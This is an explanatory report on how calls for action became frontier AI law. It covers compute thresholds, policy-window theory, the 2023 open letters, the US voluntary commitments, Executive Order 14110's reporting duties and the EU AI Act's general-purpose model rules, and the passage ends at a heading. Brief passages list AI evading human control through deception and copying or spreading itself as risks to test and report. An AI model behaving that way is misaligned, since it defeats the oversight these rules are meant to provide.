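# From calls for government action to enacted frontier AI regulation

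## How a demand for government action becomes an enforceable rule

Frontier AI regulation places legal duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2021 no government had such a law in force. By August 2026 three American states had enacted statutes on developers' plans for managing severe risks, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). By then the European Union had also put obligations on the same developers through its AI Act.

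*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI systems, and almost 150 that became law. Ordinary politics accounts for much of the gap, but people who call for action also tend to name a worry without giving the details that a court or a compliance officer would need.

### Which models and companies count as frontier

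Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The models that fit this definition change every few months, which makes it useless in a statute, because a company must be able to tell on a given day whether the law applies to it. Most legislators have therefore used a numerical threshold based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 processor running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would need more than half a million such processors for a week.

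The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a line ten times higher, 10^26, and pair it with annual revenue of at least $500 million, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sets out in a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks up to June 2026. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

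Heim and Koessler give six reasons for basing a rule on training compute. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. The figure is easy to calculate. A developer who uses less compute to escape the law will usually end up with a weaker model. The developer can estimate the figure before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it, and it rises with cost, so small firms fall below the threshold without a special exemption. The early estimate matters most for a law that aims to prevent harm, because a duty to test can't depend on dangers that only testing would reveal. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as a first filter. A model above the threshold would require notification to the government and an evaluation (a structured test of what the model can do), and the results would determine which safeguards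 the developer needs.

Training compute has become a worse filter since Heim and Koessler wrote. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, whose gains came largely from reinforcement learning and from extra computation while it answers a question. A threshold based on the main training run captures neither well. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, and its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Which compute to count has also become contentious. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving out fine-tuning, the later rounds of training that adjust a model's behaviour, because it usually took about 1 percent as much compute as the main run. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that all such later training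 made up 10 to 20 percent of the total, enough to determine whether a borderline model crosses the threshold.

A revenue threshold is meant to spare universities and start-ups, but it would also miss a well-funded laboratory that has no product to sell and so no revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose a threshold based on a company's annual spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as an illustrative figure. Spending above that threshold would be enough on its own to bring the whole company under the law. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, so this threshold should need updating less often than one based on models.

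### The forms a rule can take

A government can use several instruments to get developers to do something, and these differ most in how easy they are to undo.

| Form | Who makes it | Who can change or undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A company, often at a government's request | The company, at any time |
| Executive order | A president or governor | The same official or a successor; a court; the legislature, by statute |
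| Statute | A legislature, in the US usually with the executive's signature | The legislature; a court; for a US state law, also Congress through preemption (a federal law's displacement of state law) |
| Agency regulation | An agency, within powers that a statute grants | The agency, through a new rulemaking; a court; the legislature |
| Code of practice | Experts, companies and officials, under a law that provides for it | The body that oversees it, by revision; a company can decline to sign |
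| Standard | A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization | The standards body; lawmakers can also stop referring to it |

An executive order is quick to issue, but it binds private companies only through powers the president already holds, and a president can revoke it at any time. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A statute takes longer to pass and is much harder to repeal, but any threshold written into it stays fixed until the legislature amends it. An agency can revise a threshold without a new vote if the legislature has given it that power and it employs people who understand the subject.

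Codes and standards matter even though neither is law by itself. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate risk, report incidents and secure their systems. These four duties are broadly worded, and the detail is in a Code of Practice that developers sign voluntarily. The duties still bind developers who don't sign. A standard is only a technical document until a statute or contract refers to it. After that, wording chosen by a committee of engineers can determine whether a company has broken the law.

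### When governments act

A finished proposal can go unused for years. The most widely used explanation of why governments eventually take some up comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who studied federal policymaking and published his account in 1984. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2018) presents it as a correction to the textbook account, in which officials find a problem, weigh the options and pick the best.

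Kingdon instead saw three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people compete to have some condition recognised as the government's business. In the policy stream, specialists float, criticise and revise proposals, often for a decade or more, until enough of the people who matter find them acceptable. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, interest-group campaigns and the public mood. Major change becomes possible when the three meet in a policy window, when a problem has attention, a worked-out proposal exists and politicians have a motive to adopt it. Windows close fast, so once one opens, in Kingdon's words, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". People therefore often have a solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to.

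Kingdon called those people policy entrepreneurs. They invest time and reputation in a proposal, keep it ready and push it when the window opens. They may be legislators, campaigners, academics or companies. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) cites research that describes large technology firms as "super policy entrepreneurs", able to work in every stream at once through lobbying, research funding and control of digital infrastructure. In Kingdon's Washington, entrepreneurs had to wait for an opportunity, but Cairney finds that in smaller systems a single determined person can sometimes create one. This finding is relevant to American frontier AI law because so much of it comes from the states.

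Some windows open on schedule, with an election or a new administration. Others follow a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that draws public and political attention to a problem. Kingdon used the term loosely, and the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, gives his definition: the event is sudden and relatively rare, it causes harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, the harm affects an identifiable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at practically the same time. Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract. According to the publisher's summary of his book *After Disaster* (1997), the Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress, whereas the Three Mile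 Island nuclear accident had less concrete results.

A proposal can also win politicians' attention without becoming law. Later scholars, whom Signé reviews, therefore split Kingdon's policy window in two. An agenda window produces a proposal that politicians take seriously. They then choose whether to adopt it during a decision window, when vetoes and the number of seats each party holds affect the outcome.

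The framework is easy to fit to any outcome once it is known. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who work within the framework, concedes the common criticism that researchers apply it without defining or measuring its central terms consistently. The framework is more useful for deciding where to look than for predicting when a law will pass.

### Six questions, and one demand taken through them

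Curl and Rozenshtein argue that an intervention works better the more precisely lawmakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. For frontier AI, that means specifying whom the rule covers, what triggers the duty, what the developer must do, which standard applies, who checks compliance, and what happens after a failure.

Hardly anyone would object to a typical demand such as "test dangerous models before release" (a hypothetical example), but no court could enforce it.

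An enforceable rule has to specify which developers it covers. Thousands of organisations release models, and a legislator who wants to reach only the handful at the frontier has to know who they are and what they are training. Governments do not have this information by default, but a reporting requirement supplies it. If every developer must notify the state of training runs above a certain size, officials soon have a list of companies and models, which they can use to set a threshold that covers only the frontier firms.

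The word "dangerous" cannot serve as the trigger because of the circularity already described, and Ball and Ramakrishnan add that it would reward companies for not looking for danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) offers an alternative by treating compute, capability and risk thresholds as tools with distinct functions, none a substitute for another. Compute can trigger the test, and the test's results can trigger the next step. The phrase "before release" also needs revising. A developer might never sell its best model but use it in-house, to trade on financial markets in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, and a duty tied to public release would not cover that use. Lawmakers could learn from reports on internal use how much this gap matters.

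An enforceable rule has to state what the developer must do. This requires evaluations, which someone must have tried before a legislature can sensibly require them. An evaluator might give a model a hundred programs with known security flaws, count how many it can break into unaided, and then test whether the score predicts anything about attacks on real systems. Much of this trial and error happens under voluntary agreements. By mid-2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had such agreements with five developers, according to CSIS.

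Suppose two companies now run that test. One allows its model a single attempt at each program, the other allows fifty, and both announce that their models passed. Their results are comparable only if a standard fixes the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the score that counts as too high. Proposals omit the standard more often than any other part. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed one frontier developer's blueprint for federal law and found that it specified preemption far more fully than measurement methods, threshold definitions or the institutions that would do the assessing. A government can also act without a standard. ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria"; if so, companies have no way of knowing how to avoid having a release blocked.

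In an independent audit, someone outside the company checks its compliance. CSIS quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the EU code's working group on technical risk mitigation, as objecting to companies that "grade their own homework". But an auditor first needs a standard to check against. Without one, the auditor can establish only whether the company followed its own plan, even if that plan is weak.

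None of the intermediate steps sets the remaining element, the consequence of failure. A company can fail by skipping the test, or its model can fail by doing badly on it. A fine might suit a skipped test, but a bad result calls for something else, perhaps an order to hold the model back until safeguards work, or liability to anyone the model later harms. Only a legislature, or an agency it has empowered, can set these consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the same blueprint treats liability for severe harms as a single principle, though the whole scheme's force depends on turning that principle into a workable rule.

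The invented demand might become the following rule. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must run the security tests in a named standard before it uses or releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An accredited auditor must confirm the results. If a model scores above the standard's limit, the developer may not deploy it until safeguards bring the score within the limit. A breach carries a civil penalty. Every clause is open to dispute, but the rule is specific enough for a company's lawyers to tell it how to comply.

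### Whether to go step by step

Few advocates expect to win all of that at once. They disagree about whether it helps to take the easier pieces first.

Some argue that early steps make later ones possible. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, may be to help policymakers and the public understand the risks, because experts still disagree about which model properties are dangerous and how to measure them. A law that required a reliable test before one existed would either block every model or approve them all. There is also a political argument for moving in steps. Signé describes a tactic of advancing a reform in increments so that decision-makers commit to each piece before they can see the full change. Modest bills have also fared better so far in the American states, where CSIS finds that the most demanding bills failed while lighter ones,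 close to what companies already did, became law. Illinois then went further than California and New York by requiring outside evaluation.

The opposing camp fears that early steps use up political will and leave weak rules in place. If policy windows are short, a legislature that uses one to pass a disclosure law may not get another for years, and its members can say in the meantime that they have dealt with AI. Cairney warns that policymakers often use a window to adopt a vague answer to an ill-defined problem, after which an idea's time may pass. DeLeo, Taylor and their co-authors observe that many laws passed after disasters only send more money to existing programmes. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* makes the sharpest version of the argument for frontier AI. It maintains that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and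 that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments within two years. ARI is campaigning for a stricter federal law, and a gap in today's statutes does not prove that passing them made a stronger one less likely, which is an inference from how policy windows work.

Much depends on whether legislators get a second opportunity to act, and on whether the first law can be extended without one. The AI Act allows the European AI Office to designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, so the office can cover a risky model that the threshold misses without new legislation. Where a statute fixes the threshold and gives no agency the power to revise it, the legislature has to make every correction itself, and each one competes with other bills for legislators' attention.

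## Open letters, voluntary commitments and the first reporting order, 2023 to January 2025

### What the 2023 letters asked for

Two public appeals in spring 2023 called for action on the most capable AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Its letter has more than 31,000 signatures.

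The letter partly answered each of the six questions an enforceable rule must settle. It covered every laboratory training models above the limit. Those laboratories were to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols with independent experts, and outside experts would audit the protocols. The limit was unclear. The letter refers to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, refers to "larger" models, and neither defined the limit with a number. A small model can outperform a large one, so a company could have complied with one version of the limit while breaking the other.

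The pause was meant to produce a safety standard, which did not yet exist. Systems that met it were supposed to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a test from criminal trials that no evaluation at the time could have applied to a language model. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" but named no verifier. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly, but it did not specify what legal power governments would use or what the penalty for ignoring the moratorium would be.

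For the longer term, the signatories wanted a dedicated regulator, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, an auditing and certification industry, and liability for harm caused by AI. No government imposed the moratorium, but several of these proposals later returned in more modest forms.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders had not signed.

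The statement answered none of the six questions. The organisers deliberately kept it short. Their preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement should "open up discussion". In Kingdon's terms, it belonged entirely to the problem stream. Officials who read it learned that the people building these systems considered them dangerous, but found nothing to put in a bill. The vagueness probably helped recruit executives who would have had to halt a training run under the March letter.

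### A proposal in stages

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out how a government might move from having almost no information about frontier AI to having enforceable safety requirements. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim.

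"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", published in July 2023, argued that three features of frontier models make ordinary product regulation a poor fit. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, during training or after release. Developers can't reliably prevent people from misusing a model after release. Models also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted it on several websites. The paper argued that some duties therefore have to apply during development, because a rule that takes effect only when a company sells a product would come too late.

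The proposal has three building blocks. One is a process for setting safety standards. Developers would try out safety practices together with academics and civil society groups. The practices that worked would become national and international standards, and eventually legal requirements. Anderljung and colleagues suggested four to begin with:

- risk assessments based on tests of a model's dangerous capabilities and of how reliably people can control it;
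- scrutiny by outside experts;
- deployment rules tied to the assessed risk, ranging from unrestricted release to no release at all;
- monitoring after release, with a new assessment when important information comes to light.

Another building block is registration and reporting, which would give regulators what the paper calls "visibility". Without it, officials may regulate the wrong companies or activities. Governments could first ask companies to disclose information voluntarily, then require disclosure, add audits, and protect employees who report dangers.

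The remaining block is compliance, with options from mild to severe. Companies could certify themselves voluntarily. A supervisory authority could demand documents, inspect sites, name offenders publicly, impose fines and, in extreme cases, bar a company from the market. At the severe end, a developer would need a licence before deploying a frontier model widely, much as a drug maker needs approval before selling a medicine. Anderljung and colleagues also considered licences for development, because a model can be stolen before release or used internally without ever being released. They cited as precedents American rules for experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens, which require permission or registration before any sale.

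"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" argued that the models of 2023 posed too little risk to justify the burden of licensing. It said that standards and reporting could begin at once, while stricter tools should wait for evidence of large-scale danger. The paper conceded that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a statute, suggested training compute as a first filter, and left open which agency should be in charge.

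### The case against early rules

Anderljung and colleagues addressed the main objections. One was that nobody yet understood what the models could do, so early rules might write the wrong practices into law. In reply, they proposed investing in standards and evaluation methods first and updating any requirements regularly. They thereby conceded much of the objection, because their proposal implied that a regulator in 2023 would have had few tested requirements to enforce.

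Another worry was that regulation would slow innovation, including AI safety research. They answered that governments should impose only the burdens needed to achieve their aims, require less of developers with fewer resources, and perhaps subsidise compliance for small organisations.

The objection about incumbents is harder to answer. A large company can afford audits and licences that would bankrupt a start-up, and officials who know less than the firms they oversee may end up deferring to them, which is known as regulatory capture. The proposal offers several concrete measures against capture: expert staff, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, independent advice, and a waiting period before a former regulator can work for a regulated company. It offers much less on incumbents' market power, mainly the subsidies and a warning that the system's designers should actively combat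 the problem. A high compute threshold protects small firms while they remain small, but a challenger would face the full cost just as it reached the frontier. Critics could also point out that employees of leading developers helped write a proposal that might lead to their competitors needing licences. That is a reason to examine the design closely, but it doesn't refute the argument for having a regulatory system.

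Some critics also rejected the term "frontier AI". *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites an article by G. Helfrich whose title calls on readers to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". The paper itself gives a fuller answer to the worry about premature rules. A legislature can write a broad principle, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, or a specific rule, such as a duty to test for certain capabilities under a named protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how companies apply them, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves.

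This approach is demanding for regulators because an official must judge whether a company's practices are good enough under a broad principle. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, but argue that judging practices is still easier than writing detailed rules from scratch. They urge governments to build up capacity quickly, and accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if their argument is wrong.

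### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

The US government began with voluntary commitments, which it could get without Congress. After several Senate hearings and a White House meeting with chief executives in May, seven developers agreed to eight commitments on 21 July 2023. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* lists the seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies joined later.

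The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They would guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The companies would also make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish what their models can and can't do. Finally, they promised to research AI's risks to society and to build systems that help with problems such as disease and climate change.

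These promises established which companies were covered and roughly what they had to do. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies already tested their models before release, and that the text did not say what the testing would involve or who would do it. The text also set no standard that models had to meet, and a company that broke its commitments risked embarrassment at most.

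*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using what the companies had publicly disclosed about their conduct. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent. The average was 54 percent in the published version and 52 percent in the earlier version of August 2025. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent in the August version.

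Scores based on public disclosures measure only what companies say about their practices. A company may protect its weights well but publish little about how it does so, to avoid helping attackers. The 17 percent is therefore weak evidence of poor security. It is much better evidence that outsiders could not tell whether the companies had kept their promise, which would be a problem even if all of them had.

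The assessment that the Benton Institute summarises found that, after one year, companies were doing more red-teaming (testing in which people attack a model to find its flaws) and more watermarking of AI-generated content, but it could not establish how much of this the commitments had caused. Commercial pressure or public attention might have produced the same result, and there was no comparable group of companies without commitments.

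In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people defended voluntary commitments as faster and more flexible than legislation, and said they let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies at work. The commitments also showed legislators which promises were too vague to check.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the more specific Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had also signed earlier commitments, as well as xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a written plan for assessing and managing severe risks, before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to explain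 at what point a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below that level. If it could not, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model.

The Seoul commitment to publish a framework by a given date was easier to monitor than a general promise to test, because anyone could check whether a company had done it. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had reached them, and companies have since rewritten their frameworks. The Seoul text gave nobody outside a company the power to object to a weaker version.

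### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, made part of this binding. Section 4.2 imposes the reporting duty on frontier developers (Federal Register, 2023). Much of the order concerns other matters, such as discrimination and the government's own use of AI.

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models". These are models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many settings, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition gives three examples: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Three of the four dangerous capabilities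 that Anderljung and colleagues had listed in July correspond closely to these examples, and the wording on human control is almost identical. The fourth, persuasive disinformation, is not among the order's examples. The drafters may have copied from the paper, or both texts may have drawn on the same discussions.

Biden used the Defense Production Act for legal authority over private companies. The Mercatus Center, a research centre critical of much regulation, describes the Act as a Cold War-era law giving presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. Under the Act, the president may require reports and records from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. This power had been delegated to the Commerce Department and then to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which surveys defence-related industries.

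In its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), BIS said that makers of military aircraft, satellites and security software already used AI, and that more capable models would improve their products. It argued that the government therefore needed to know who was building such models, whether the models worked reliably and whether attackers could steal or manipulate them, and that it needed to prepare for adversaries who might use them to develop weapons. This reasoning supports collecting information, but it would have been a much weaker basis for barring a company from releasing a model, which the order did not try to do.

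The reporting duty depended on the computing power used in training. Commerce could set its own technical conditions and had to update them regularly, but until it set them, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order doesn't explain the difference. The likely reason is that a specialised biological model can become dangerous with far less computing power than a general one, so a single threshold would have either missed the biological models or covered many harmless chatbots.

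Developers can calculate training compute in advance, so the duty could also cover companies that had only shown an intent to develop such a model, and the government could learn of a project before training began.

Developers had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it physically and against cyberattacks;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
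- the results of red-team tests, and any measures taken in response.

The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department, 270 days to write guidance on red-team testing. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had carried out on four matters: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. A company that had run no such tests had nothing to report, so at this stage the order did not require testing.

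A separate duty covered computing clusters, the large groups of linked processors used to train models. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. That is roughly 320,000 Nvidia A100 processors, the example Heim and Koessler used. Such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in just under twelve days at full theoretical speed, but in practice training runs well below that speed. Officials would learn from these reports who had the capacity to train a frontier model, including owners who rented out their clusters and trained nothing themselves.

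The order also directed Commerce to propose rules that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models on their machines. That part was based on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but used the same 10^26 figure as its starting point.

Section 4.2 specified little about who would check companies or what would follow a failure. It required reports to the government but set no penalty of its own, no level of risk that counted as too high and no procedure for stopping a dangerous model. In the terms of *Frontier AI Regulation*, the order mandated visibility, directed NIST to start on standards and left compliance with safety standards for later.

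### A rule that never took effect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as possible developers on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. The survey collected answers only once, so BIS published a proposed rule in September to make reporting regular. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the rule as a way for the government to keep pace with the technology.

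| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Same threshold, in a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, links above 100 Gbit/s, one data centre | More than 10^20 operations per second, links above 300 Gbit/s, no single-site condition |
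| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, covering plans for the next six months |

Under the proposal, a company planning a large training run would have emailed BIS by the next quarterly deadline. BIS would have sent questions on the subjects in the order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company with nothing further to report would have confirmed this each quarter for seven quarters before it could stop. The government would have treated all of this as confidential, so the public would have learned little directly.

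In the draft, BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as two operations. AI training consists largely of this calculation, and an engineer might otherwise have counted it as one operation, which could have halved a company's reported total.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large technology firms, and that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on compliance. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours, a small burden for a company that can afford such a training run. BIS also acknowledged that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the 10^26 threshold. The rule was aimed at the next generation of models, which suited its purpose but meant that officials had little experience of whether the threshold covered the right ones.

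During the comment period, Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using computing thresholds as the trigger, on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. BIS could have revised the thresholds, since the order provided for regular updates, but it had little time because comments closed on 11 October, less than four weeks before the presidential election. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as unfinished, based on a copy made on 15 November.

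President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Defense Production Act still allowed the president to demand the reports that the order had required, but it did not oblige him to, and Trump did not want them. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), the administration also asked agencies to rescind actions they had taken under the order.

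Repealing a final rule would have required a new rulemaking, but the rule probably would not have lasted long either, since the new administration controlled the agency and opposed the policy. The duty had lasted less than 15 months, and Congress had passed no statute to keep it in force.

### What outlived the order

The California and New York statutes kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations after the order was revoked. The threshold was practical for state legislators because companies had already had to measure their training runs against it and the Commerce Department had worked out how to count operations. These advantages don't show that models become dangerous at 10^26. The order itself used the figure as a placeholder until Commerce could set something better.

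The vocabulary also survived. Red-teaming, the protection of model weights, and the grouping of severe risks under weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control had moved from specialist papers into an official document, so later drafters could use these terms instead of inventing their own. Some of the organisations remained, including the AI institute inside NIST, which was renamed.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 returned federal policy to frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the one he had revoked. The new order directs agencies to identify "covered frontier models" through classified tests of their cyber capabilities instead of a compute threshold, and asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine such models before sharing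 them with other trusted partners. Unlike the revoked order, it makes participation voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline.

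## How the EU added general-purpose AI to a law already under negotiation, 2021 to 2026

A later president was able to cancel Executive Order 14110 with a signature. The European Union put its duties on frontier developers into a regulation, the AI Act, which applies directly in every member state and stays in force until the EU's legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 to govern how people use AI. Rules for general-purpose models were added later, during negotiations with national governments and the European Parliament that lasted until December 2023.

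### A bill about uses

The bill sorted applications of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring, and put detailed requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. For some others it required only transparency with users, and it placed no new obligations on most, including spam filters. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes this as a product safety approach whose main legal basis was harmonising the EU's single market. Product safety law works well when a manufacturer knows what a product is for and can test it for that purpose.

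A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test. In *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*, Zenner, who advised a member of the European Parliament on the Act, calls such models "digital plasticine" and mentions more than 1,300 documented uses of GPT-3.5 alone. He gives the example of OpenAI supplying a model, the software firm SAP building a recruitment tool on it, and Hamburg's city hall using the tool on job applicants. Under the Commission's bill, OpenAI would have had no legal duties. The duties would have started with SAP, which would have had to vouch for a system without enough information about its most important part.

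According to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute and other organisations warned in the August 2021 consultation that the bill did not address general-purpose AI. That November, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council (the body of national governments that legislates jointly with Parliament), suggested that such systems might need separate rules. France took over the chair in 2022 and advanced a proposal to handle them separately. By the end of that year, the governments had agreed a joint position that extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. They left the Commission to settle later the hard question of how those requirements would work in practice.

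### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein and colleagues write that its popularity surprised EU legislators. Some critics go further and say it showed the AI Act was obsolete before it had passed. Uuk responds that legislators already knew about the gap and that ChatGPT only made it "politically impossible to ignore". He works for the Future of Life Institute, which had issued one of the warnings, so his account needs checking against other evidence.

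He is right about the gap. The Council's position came within weeks of ChatGPT's release, far too soon for 27 governments to have drafted it in response. *Byte by byte*, a report on lobbying by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, also dates the debate in Parliament to the summer of 2022. It reports that shortly before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI told the EU that regulation should address the risk of applications, not the technology. OpenAI is unlikely to have argued this unless someone was already thinking of regulating models.

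But the word "only" undersells what happened next, because the content of the proposals changed as well as the attention they received.

| Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No separate rules; duties depend on the use |
| Council position, late 2022 | Some high-risk requirements extend to general-purpose systems; the Commission fills in the details later |
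| Parliament position, June 2023 | Separate duties for "foundation models", with extra transparency duties for generative ones |
| Political agreement, December 2023 | Duties for all general-purpose models, and further duties for those with systemic risk |

The Council had extended a scheme designed for particular uses of AI to general-purpose AI. In March 2023, Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, tried something similar. They proposed classifying any system that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Conservative members objected that this would cover many harmless activities. By June, Parliament had switched to a design that gave a model's developer duties regardless of how others later used the model. ChatGPT was probably one of several causes of this change. The release of GPT-4, the open letter calling for a pause, and heavy lobbying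 all came in the same months.

Academic work on the period gives limited help in separating these causes. For *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) used computational text analysis and close reading to track how EU policy documents and news articles discussed AI risk around the time of ChatGPT's rise and the Act's introduction. They found an emphasis on cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power between regions, AI literacy and the effects of risks that occur at scale, but their findings don't establish when officials noticed the gap in the bill. In *General-Purpose AI regulation*, Palaskas uses documents, a survey and interviews to study Parliament's part. In his preliminary findings, he credits Parliament with negotiating the definition of general-purpose AI and adding provisions on it, and notes that members drew on civil society's input and their own earlier resolutions.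 This fits Uuk's account that the ideas had been developed before they became urgent, though people who took part in a negotiation may overstate how much they achieved.

In Kingdon's terms, advocates in the EU also had an advantage over the American signatories of the 2023 letters, because a bill was already before the legislature, with committees, negotiators and a deadline set by the 2024 European elections. They needed an amendment, which is much easier to get than a new law.

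### Lobbying and the December 2023 compromise

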